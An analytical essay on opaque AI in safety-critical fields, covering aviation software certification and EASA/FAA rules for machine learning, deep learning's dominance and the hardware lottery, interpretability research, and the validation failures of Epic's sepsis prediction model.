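Certifiers of ordinary aircraft software want to trace every function from a requirement to the code that carries it out. The usual standard, DO-178C, is strictest where a failure could cause a crash. Engineers break each aircraft requirement into detailed software requirements, write code to meet them and test the code against them. They also look for code that no requirement explains, because it might do something unexpected.

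Suppose a simple program must warn the pilots if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself:

| Test | Below 500 feet? | Wheels up? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Warning |
| 2 | No | Yes | No warning |
| 3 | Yes | No | No warning |

Tests 1 and 2 show that height matters, and tests 1 and 3 show that the wheels matter. If a test fails, an engineer can find the faulty line.

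Engineers train a neural network to recognise runways in camera images by giving it examples, because nobody can write down what a runway looks like in every combination of rain, glare, snow and worn paint. The network's behaviour depends on a very large number of learned values, few of which correspond to a written requirement. Testing every line of code doesn't help much, because processing a single image may run all the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image. Research on explaining neural networks may eventually let engineers trace some of this behaviour back to requirements.

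EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, also says in a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific that it may be hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking down requirements, and that this behaviour depends on the training data as well as the code.

Test flights alone cannot provide the missing evidence. Regulators generally want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Certifiers cannot test ordinary software for that long either, so they rely heavily on tracing how engineers built it.

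EASA's proposed substitute is "learning assurance". A developer would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent them, and test the system on new examples, including unusual ones. After approval, the operator would watch for declining performance. Engineers can also use a conventional program to check the network's output and keep mistakes from reaching the controls.

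MCAS was conventional software and did what Boeing had designed it to do. Engineers could trace why it pushed the nose down, but tracing code to a requirement shows that the program follows the requirement, not that the requirement is safe. Explanations must also reach the people who have to act on them, and the pilots had not heard of MCAS.

### What regulators allow

EASA's plans distinguish four levels of AI. At level 0, AI analyses information without any link to decisions. At level 1 it assists people, and at level 2 it can act under their supervision. Level 3 covers systems that operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA's 2024 guidance covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2.

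In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover levels 1 and 2, but only for supervised and unsupervised learning, which find patterns in labelled and unlabelled data respectively. EASA postponed work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the proposal also allows "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

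A draft that EASA (2026) released in June goes further by covering reinforcement learning and level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The draft is guidance for consultation and does not authorise anyone to fly such a system.

The FAA has been less ambitious. Its 2024 roadmap favours gradual adoption, starting with lower-risk uses, and relies on existing rules and industry standards where possible. It also distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards. The latter are much harder to certify because they can change after testing. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have worked together since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aircraft.

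For airliners, the position is roughly this:

| Position | Uses | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Largely open | Predictive maintenance, route planning and analysis of safety data | People or ordinary software can check the results |
| Restricted | Advice to pilots or air traffic controllers, and actions under their supervision | Developers must agree with the regulator on what evidence is enough |
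| Closed in practice | Critical flight control without human supervision, and systems that keep learning in flight | There is no settled way to show that they are safe enough |

Whether a tool needs its own approval depends on how much people rely on it as well as on the technology. EASA suggests that a tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently checks its output. It would need approval if a safety decision depended on the unchecked output.

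So far there is little evidence that competition has lowered the standard for learning systems in aircraft. These systems are not locked in either. Conventional autopilots work well, so airlines do not depend on neural networks for flying, and regulators can still reject a design before the industry comes to depend on it. If anything, lock-in favours the older software, because certification relies on engineers being able to trace the code line by line.

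Opacity restricts where airlines can use AI, which supports part of the prediction about safety-critical sectors. Aviation has kept opaque systems out of its most critical functions more strictly than medicine, where regulators have approved many of them. This strictness has protected passengers so far, and aviation still has useful automation. However, it may delay some systems that could prevent accidents. EASA acknowledges that some uses of AI reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods cannot provide.

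These restrictions still apply. A common standard could relax them for advisory systems first, because the evidence needed is easier to produce and a pilot can still reject bad advice. But pilots may not reliably catch bad advice, since EASA warns that people may trust AI too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The two MAX crews were in the loop, but they had only minutes to understand a system that nobody had explained to them.

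## Deep learning as the dominant design in AI

Aviation regulators keep neural networks out of an airliner's most critical functions because engineers cannot trace how the networks reach their results. If other kinds of AI were just as capable and easier to check, aircraft makers could use those instead. But nearly all leading AI systems rely on deep learning, and some researchers worry that the field is locked in to an opaque design.

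Deep learning has strong increasing returns, because chips, data, software and skills all favour it. There is much less evidence that a more transparent method could have matched it on language or images. The case for lock-in is stronger for systems that make predictions from a simple table of facts, because transparent models are often just as accurate on these tasks and many organisations use opaque ones anyway.

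### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery", in a paper of that name, for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning, which was held back for decades until suitable hardware and software became available.

Most of the ideas behind deep learning were old. Backpropagation, a method for adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors, dates from 1963, and researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 it had been used to train networks to recognise images. But computers were then badly suited to running these networks. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the results. The sums within a layer of neurons don't depend on one another, so a suitable chip could do them all at once. Ordinary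 processors did them more or less one by one and lost time fetching numbers from memory.

Graphics chips, developed for video games and films, could do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Symbolic AI, deep learning's older rival, relies on people to write down knowledge and rules for a program to follow. Most AI researchers worked on it from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and it benefited from the tools of the time. AI students learned the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which handled logic well but made neural networks awkward to build. Engineers also designed much of the specialised AI hardware of the 1980s for logic.

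Deep learning therefore needed luck, but it also overtook an established and more transparent rival. In Arthur's model, by contrast, the winner wins because of an early lead.

Once deep learning was ahead, it benefited from increasing returns. Its success attracted money for more data and computing power. Google and Facebook maintained free software tools, TensorFlow and PyTorch, that made neural networks much easier to build, and researchers trained in deep learning instead of other methods. When Hooker was writing, a new chip typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it made commercial sense only if people would use it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore followed demand and concentrated on the calculations that existing networks already used.

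This can make it harder to try something new. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard about capsule networks, an unusual type of neural network meant to better recognise rotated objects and identify how an object's parts fit together. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and Google's own AI chips. Nobody knows whether they would have been better with chips designed for them, and Hooker acknowledges that such questions are hard to answer.

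*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. As chip makers tune their products to transformers, other approaches may fall behind for lack of efficient hardware. Its example is text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and refines it in steps instead of writing one word after another.

Researchers have some influence over hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to make them. Start-ups such as Liquid AI, Inception and Pathway are trying to improve on the transformer, as the news site Newsroom America noted in August 2026. But these companies still build neural networks, so if one of them succeeds, AI could stop depending on the transformer but remain just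 as opaque.

### Did AI research become narrower?

If deep learning were crowding out its alternatives, AI researchers should be working on a narrower range of subjects. Klinger and colleagues looked for this narrowing in 1.84 million papers posted on the website arXiv between 1986 and August 2020, about 100,000 of which were about AI. They used a computer program to identify topics from words that tend to appear together in the papers' summaries, and had more than 550 topics left after discarding the uninformative ones.

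They then measured diversity in three ways. An invented example with 100 papers on four topics shows the difference:

| | Even field | Lopsided field |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on each topic | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 85, 5, 5, 5 |
| Concentration (each topic's share, squared and added up) | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Weitzman measure (how different the topics are, whatever their size) | Same | Same |
| Rao-Stirling measure (shares and differences combined) | 0.75 | 0.27 |

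The last row is based on the assumption that every topic is equally different from every other. A field can therefore become more concentrated without changing the Weitzman measure, as long as someone still works on the unusual topics.

The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017, as measured by concentration and by Rao-Stirling. Diversity on the Weitzman measure grew earlier and also mostly levelled off. In their summary for the OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, Mateos-Garcia and Klinger date the change to the mid-2010s and describe it as stagnation followed by the start of a decline. The general pattern held when the researchers changed how they identified AI papers, used a different sorting program and took the same number of papers from each year.

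The study's title overstates this result. Diversity stopped growing, but on these measures AI research was still more varied in 2020 than in 2012, before deep learning took off. Deep learning seems to have broadened the field at first, as people found new uses for it.

The measures also depend on each topic's share of papers, not on the amount of work. If a topic falls from 10% of 1,000 papers to 2% of 20,000, its share shrinks by four-fifths but its number of papers grows from 100 to 400. This matters because AI research was growing so fast that 60% of the AI papers date from after 2018. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the range of ideas researchers were exploring.

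In equal-sized samples, company research was narrower than other research on all three measures. Companies concentrated on advertising, recommendations, language, computer vision and the hardware for large models. Universities did relatively more on medical scans, healthcare, law and ethics. This fits the prediction that AI will serve advertising better than medicine, although a university paper on medical scans may well use deep learning too.

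The difference was less clear for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 companies, universities and other institutions, adjusting for how much each published. Companies usually had narrower research, but the difference was statistically clear in only 5 of 18 versions of the analysis. Some of the institutions with the narrowest research were leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford.

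Papers involving companies had about twice as many citations as other papers, even after the researchers allowed for topic and year. About 60% of company papers also had a university co-author. Companies could therefore have influenced what other researchers worked on, but the study doesn't establish that they did. Elite universities may have chosen the same topics as companies because those topics were producing results.

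The study is dated, since its data end more than two years before ChatGPT's release. It covers only research that people chose to publish, and it doesn't measure how much harm a loss of diversity would do. Some of that diversity may have been of little use, for example if academics stuck with old methods because they lacked the skills or computers for newer ones.

### Does accuracy require opacity?

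In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) described the common assumption that accurate models must be complicated, and therefore opaque, as a myth. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 pieces of information about a person, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret.

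Using data from Broward County in Florida, an algorithm called CORELS produced a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
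4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This model was about as accurate as COMPAS and made each kind of mistake about as often. It is also much easier to challenge. Suppose a 30-year-old man has four offences on file, but one belongs to somebody else with the same name. He can see that correcting the file would change the prediction, and that the model doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS doesn't use it either, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

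CORELS finds such models by looking for the lowest value of

share of predictions that are wrong + (penalty × number of rules).

With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, a three-rule model that is wrong 35% of the time scores 0.38. A ten-rule model that is wrong 33% of the time scores 0.43, so CORELS would select the shorter one. An extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Finding the best list of rules can be very hard because there are many possible lists, but CORELS took less than a minute with the Florida data.

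Complexity can also make a model less accurate in practice. If a model needs forms with 130 entries and clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin found another advantage of simple models in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Seeing how a model worked helped more than changing the algorithm, because it let the team find and correct mistakes in the data.

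COMPAS is a poor example of what is wrong with deep learning, however. Experts designed it without machine learning, and it is opaque because its formula is a trade secret. Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published the formula. The comparison also doesn't show that the three rules are good enough for deciding who goes to prison, since two equally accurate models can both make many mistakes.

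The example is more useful as evidence about incentives. A company can charge for a secret formula but would struggle to charge for three rules that fit on a card. If a typing error keeps someone in prison longer, the prisoner suffers and the company usually loses nothing. Rudin adds that researchers learn deep learning but not how to build transparent models, that good software for transparent models is scarce, and that building one takes more time and expertise. A shortage of skills and tools can therefore keep opaque models in use even where they predict no better. This is the clearest evidence of lock-in to opaque models, and the remedy would often be fairly cheap.

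Rudin's result applies mainly to structured data, such as a table with columns for age and number of offences. Each column means something to a person, so people can understand rules that use it. A photograph's data are the brightness and colour of each pixel. Knowing that the 4,000th pixel is dark is almost no help in telling whether the picture contains a cat, because the cat could be anywhere, at any size and in any light. Words carry more meaning than pixels, but their meaning depends heavily on context. For example, "He left the bank" could be about money or a river.

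Simple rules can work on images and language only after the raw data has been turned into useful concepts. People tried for decades to write these concepts down, with limited success. Deep learning finds them automatically but spreads them across many learned weights. Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision but argued that image models could still be partly transparent, for example by comparing a new case with similar past ones.

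### Locked in, or simply better?

Deep learning may dominate work on images and language simply because it works best. Its critics expected it to reach its limits sooner than it did. In 2020 Hooker noted that nearly doubling the size of one image-recognition network had raised its accuracy only from 78.8% to about 80%, and that training the language model GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million. Klinger and colleagues said one weakness of deep learning was its limited ability to handle anything unlike its training data. Larger models have since become far more capable. By 2026 they were translating whole programs, such as Bun, and finding flaws in Linux.

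The strongest remaining criticism is about checking these systems, not about what they can do. Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University in Leicester, argues that they are unsuitable for any serious use. Engineers normally keep a large program under control by building it from parts. They can test each part separately and rely on it without thinking about its inner workings. According to Boiten, a neural network has no parts of this kind, which causes three difficulties:

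- Engineers can only test the whole system, and there are far too many possible inputs to try more than a tiny fraction of them.
- Many systems can give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer doesn't show that the next will be correct.
- Retraining a network to fix one error can introduce another somewhere else.

Boiten also calls generative AI a dead end, predicting that it will become more plausible but not fundamentally more reliable. That prediction looks much weaker now, but greater ability doesn't solve the problem of checking AI's work and can make it worse, because people find it harder to judge work they could not have done themselves. In Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, raises a similar concern. He expects computers to produce solutions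 in physics that no physicist can understand, which would defeat the purpose of physics, though he hopes other tools will be able to break these solutions into manageable pieces.

Boiten does see a place for neural networks as components of larger systems that can reliably catch their mistakes. Bun's developers did roughly this when they tested the AI's code automatically. The approach works well when a correct answer is easy to recognise, but it helps much less with a medical diagnosis that nobody can confirm for months.

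There is little sign that competition between companies originally made AI opaque. Researchers developed the main ideas when they had hardly any commercial value, and neural networks spread because they performed better. Competition may later have discouraged the search for alternatives. Klinger and colleagues cite an economic model in which firms race towards whatever pays off soonest, even when another line of research would be worth more in the long run. But nobody has identified a promising transparent method for processing language that companies dropped because of competition.

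As with nuclear reactors, nobody can observe what a rival design would have become with the same investment. The human brain achieves intelligence with far less energy and far fewer examples than today's networks need, which Hooker takes as a reason not to rely on them alone. But the brain isn't transparent either, so it doesn't prove that a capable system can be easy to understand. If a better method was possible, deep learning's dominance is probably second-degree path dependence, because nobody could have identified that method at the time.

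### Can people learn to understand neural networks?

A flaw in a dominant design matters less if people can fix it without replacing the design. Interpretability researchers are trying to fix the opacity of deep learning by working out what happens inside a network. Their methods differ from the "explanations" that Rudin criticised, which often come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The second model can produce the same results in a different way, for example by using race to predict a risk score that the original model calculated from age and criminal record.

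Two leading interpretability teams have become less ambitious. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that their group at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards more immediate safety problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into understandable components, but now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that reading what a model writes is becoming a less dependable way to find out how it reached a decision.

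Nick Cammarata took a much more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in October 2026. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had earlier helped establish the idea that networks are tangled. Evidence for this included a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks with too few neurons pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. If so, a neuron's activity means little until somebody has untangled the concepts.

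Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, and that the neuron detects a V shape that cats' faces and cars share. Other neurons respond to one thing at first and later to related things as well. In a language model, a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model. But the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how much of a neuron's weak activity researchers include. Cammarata describes the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

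Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested parts of it on another Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on a small share of strong signals. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using the description, a second model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The study confirmed that some neurons combine unrelated jobs.

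Other researchers are unconvinced. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Nanda also disputes Cammarata's conclusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

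Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Describing neurons one at a time doesn't explain how millions of them combine to produce an answer. The results weaken Boiten's claim that a network has no meaningful internal structure, but they don't provide parts that an engineer could test separately and then trust. An accuracy of 95% is also far below what an aircraft certifier would need.

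Some tools examine a network's intermediate steps instead of its individual neurons. Anthropic's "Jacobian lens" reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its work. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds concepts the model uses in its reasoning, though they present this as an early result. Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried teaching people what a network has learned. Chess grandmasters studied puzzles that illustrated ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and got better at solving such puzzles, though it is harder to tell how fully they understood the ideas.

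Researchers can also try to design networks that are easier to understand from the start. Cammarata retrained the image-recognition network with a more modern design, without making it bigger or changing its training data. The share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%. If larger networks behave the same way, some opacity may come from avoidable design faults rather than a trade-off with accuracy.

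OpenAI researchers have trained small language models in which nearly all the connections between neurons are zero. This makes it possible to trace how a model does simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a program. But such models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply full blocks of numbers. Hooker had already pointed out that these chips gain little speed when the zeros are scattered. This is probably the best reason to suspect that the hardware lottery is holding back a more transparent kind of language model. Nobody has shown that such a model would work at the size of today's leading models, even on better chips.

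### What could reduce the dependence on opaque models

Deep learning has spread beyond advertising and search despite its opacity. Programmers, scientists and doctors use it widely, though aviation restricts it. The people a system assesses often bear the risk, because they can neither inspect it nor choose another.

No rival has displaced deep learning. Klinger and colleagues suggest that governments fund neglected methods and give universities more computing power, but they see three obstacles. Politicians want quick results, so they prefer methods that already work. Officials struggle to tell a promising unusual idea from a bad one. Public research budgets are small beside those of the large technology companies. Rules that make companies pay for their systems' failures might have more effect, because they would give companies their own reason to look for alternatives.

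Rudin proposed two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban an opaque model whenever a transparent model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate transparent alternatives are. Either rule could make a real difference to risk scores and loan decisions, where good alternatives already exist. The stricter rule would not affect most language and image systems unless someone builds transparent ones that perform as well. Under the milder rule, a court or bank would at least know how much accuracy it gained by using a system it can't inspect.

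## The Epic sepsis model and opaque AI in medicine

Medicine has been less cautious than aviation, and many American hospitals have adopted prediction software without testing it first. The best-known example is a tool that warns of sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, and prompt treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the tool in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when the first independent test found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

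The problem with the Epic sepsis model was that hospitals lacked good evidence that it worked. People often present the case as a failure of opaque AI, but the model was fairly simple, and according to Epic its customers could look up the formula.

### How the model spread

Early sepsis is easy to miss because fever and a fast heart rate have many other causes. Researchers had developed many warning models, but few hospitals adopted them. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* describes how suppliers of health records came to provide them instead. Epic could put a warning into software that doctors and nurses already had open all day, so a hospital didn't need a new supplier or a new connection to its patient data. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 56% of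 American hospitals and health systems used Epic. Federal agencies also judged hospitals on sepsis, which gave managers a reason to act.

Regulation did little to slow the spread. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from medical device rules if clinicians can review the basis for the advice. MedCity News (2021) reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had never reviewed many of the models hospitals used. FDA guidance did not make clear until 2022 that software raising an alarm about sepsis counts as a device.

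Replacing a records system is expensive. A hospital has to move years of patient data, retrain almost all its staff and reconnect its laboratories, pharmacy and billing. Partners HealthCare in Boston, now Mass General Brigham, budgeted about $1.2 billion for its move to Epic in the 2010s. No hospital would replace its records system because of one poor warning tool. A hospital can switch the tool off, but a rival tool has to work inside Epic's software, and the hospital has to buy, connect and test it.

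### The Michigan test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. To decide who had sepsis, the researchers combined a federal surveillance definition with diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ damage. They counted a stay as flagged if the score reached 6, the hospital's alert threshold. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

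| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 843 of the 6,971 flagged stays, about 12%, involved sepsis. These figures count each stay once, however often the score crossed the threshold.

Most of the true alerts came too late to matter or flagged sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. In 660 of the 843 stays with true alerts, the patient received antibiotics in time anyway. In the other 183, or one for every 38 stays the model flagged, an alert might have led to earlier treatment. In roughly 680 more stays, clinicians did not give antibiotics in time and the model raised no alert.

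The researchers also measured how well the scores separated patients with and without sepsis, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

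### Predicting what doctors already suspected

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, traced the gap to how Epic built the model. Epic trained it on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although hospitals differ in how they bill. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs, so the model could look accurate by picking up signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

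In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
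| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians began testing or treating for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance before clinicians had acted. Having less data early in a stay may explain some of the drop in performance, but the drop fits Singh's explanation well. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the researchers suspect the patient data encode clinicians' suspicions.

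The model did worse in two county emergency departments in Texas. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that it caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases there, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had used a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. But a higher threshold would also miss more than 67% of cases, and the AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

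According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. This is a better argument. If checking a patient took five minutes, finding each of these patients would take about three hours of staff time, which might be worthwhile for such a deadly condition. But the model would help only if staff kept responding to alerts that were usually wrong. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that doctors ignored them and some hospitals turned them off.

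Other evidence was more favourable to Epic. The company cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Epic also said, in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that its model flagged 27% fewer patients than a common older scoring method, so the alternative to a poor model was sometimes a method that flagged even more patients.

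Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that work on it began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study's publication can't have prompted the work. Epic adopted an international definition of sepsis, and hospitals could now train the model on their own patients' data.

The second version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At a threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. However, the researchers left out patients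 who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model at that point. This excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

Results also depend on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 at Mass General Brigham under three standard definitions.

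Most of these figures are based on each patient's highest score during a whole hospital stay, but a nurse has to respond to alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC at three Boston-area hospitals of 0.86 for whole stays but only 0.62 for individual predictions, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Training the model on their own patients, which these hospitals had not done, would probably have helped. Mass General Brigham had done so, and its AUC for individual predictions was 0.84.

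None of these three studies tested whether the new version saves lives, which depends partly on what staff do after an alert. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that deaths fell by 18% when a New Jersey health system sent alerts from Epic's separate score for general deterioration straight to emergency teams.

### A lemon without a race

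There is little sign that competition lowered the standard. Epic was selling to hospitals that already used its records system, and nobody has shown that it skipped tests to beat a competitor. Weak competition may have contributed to the problem, because hospitals took the tool that came with their records system instead of comparing several. The case fits the lemons problem better, since buyers had only the seller's figures to rely on. But other large hospitals could have tested the model on their own records, as Michigan Medicine did when it found the fault.

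Hospitals are locked into their records system much more firmly than into the sepsis tool. Yet in August 2025, three years after a new version of the tool came out, more than 100 health care organisations still used the old version, while 95 used the new one. To upgrade, Mass General Brigham had to match the new model's inputs to its own records and train it on about 250,000 past visits. This is far less work than changing records systems, so hospitals that keep the old version may be passing up an improvement worth the effort, which would be close to third-degree path dependence.

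Better tools may also exist outside Epic. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that published results for several rival models are generally stronger, though the results come from different hospitals. Bayesian Health (2026) announced in September that Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, had approved an extra payment to hospitals that use its rival sepsis monitor, which grew out of work at Johns Hopkins University.

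The first version entered a safety-critical sector despite its flaw. Clinicians lost time to false alarms, and patients faced the risk that someone would wrongly take the lack of an alert as reassurance. Nobody has measured whether the flaw led to deaths. At Michigan, about 60% of the patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics because doctors did not depend on it. An outside test exposed the flaw, and a better version is gradually replacing the old one, but no regulator forced the change.

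### Has opacity kept AI out of medicine?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can have serious consequences. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on their review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk. Most used decades-old statistical methods with few inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is harder to anticipate how a complicated model will fail. Regulators such as the FDA slow adoption further, and organisations need time to change how they work.

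They give Epic's sepsis model as an example of the danger of complex models, but it is a poor fit for their argument. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score. This is one of the decades-old methods they contrast with complex ones. The second version, which combines many decision trees, is more accurate, though much harder to follow. The first version also spread to hundreds of hospitals within three years, so safety concerns did not slow its adoption much.

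Opaque AI has since become common in medicine. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, counts 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices. Most of them analyse medical images. In an American Medical Association survey, 66% of doctors said they used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool searches medical research, said in 2025 that more than 40% of American doctors used it every day.

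These figures don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because a device can be authorised without hospitals using it. Also, in the same survey, about one doctor in five used AI for notes or billing codes, but about one in eight used it to help with a diagnosis.

The difference matters for safety because some outputs are easier for a doctor to check than others. A doctor can correct an AI-drafted note from memory of the appointment, and can read a study that an AI tool finds. A warning that a patient will develop sepsis tomorrow is much harder to check, and acting on it may change the outcome. The boundary isn't sharp, though. A drug allergy missing from a note can lead to a dangerous prescription, and a search tool that recommends a dose is close to making a treatment decision.

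The prediction that medicine would go without useful AI therefore looks too strong. Opacity seems to have slowed the use of AI that makes decisions without a doctor more than the use of AI that assists doctors. Even when AI would decide without a doctor, liability, the cost of connecting new software and the need to reorganise work may matter as much as opacity.

### Accuracy or explanation?

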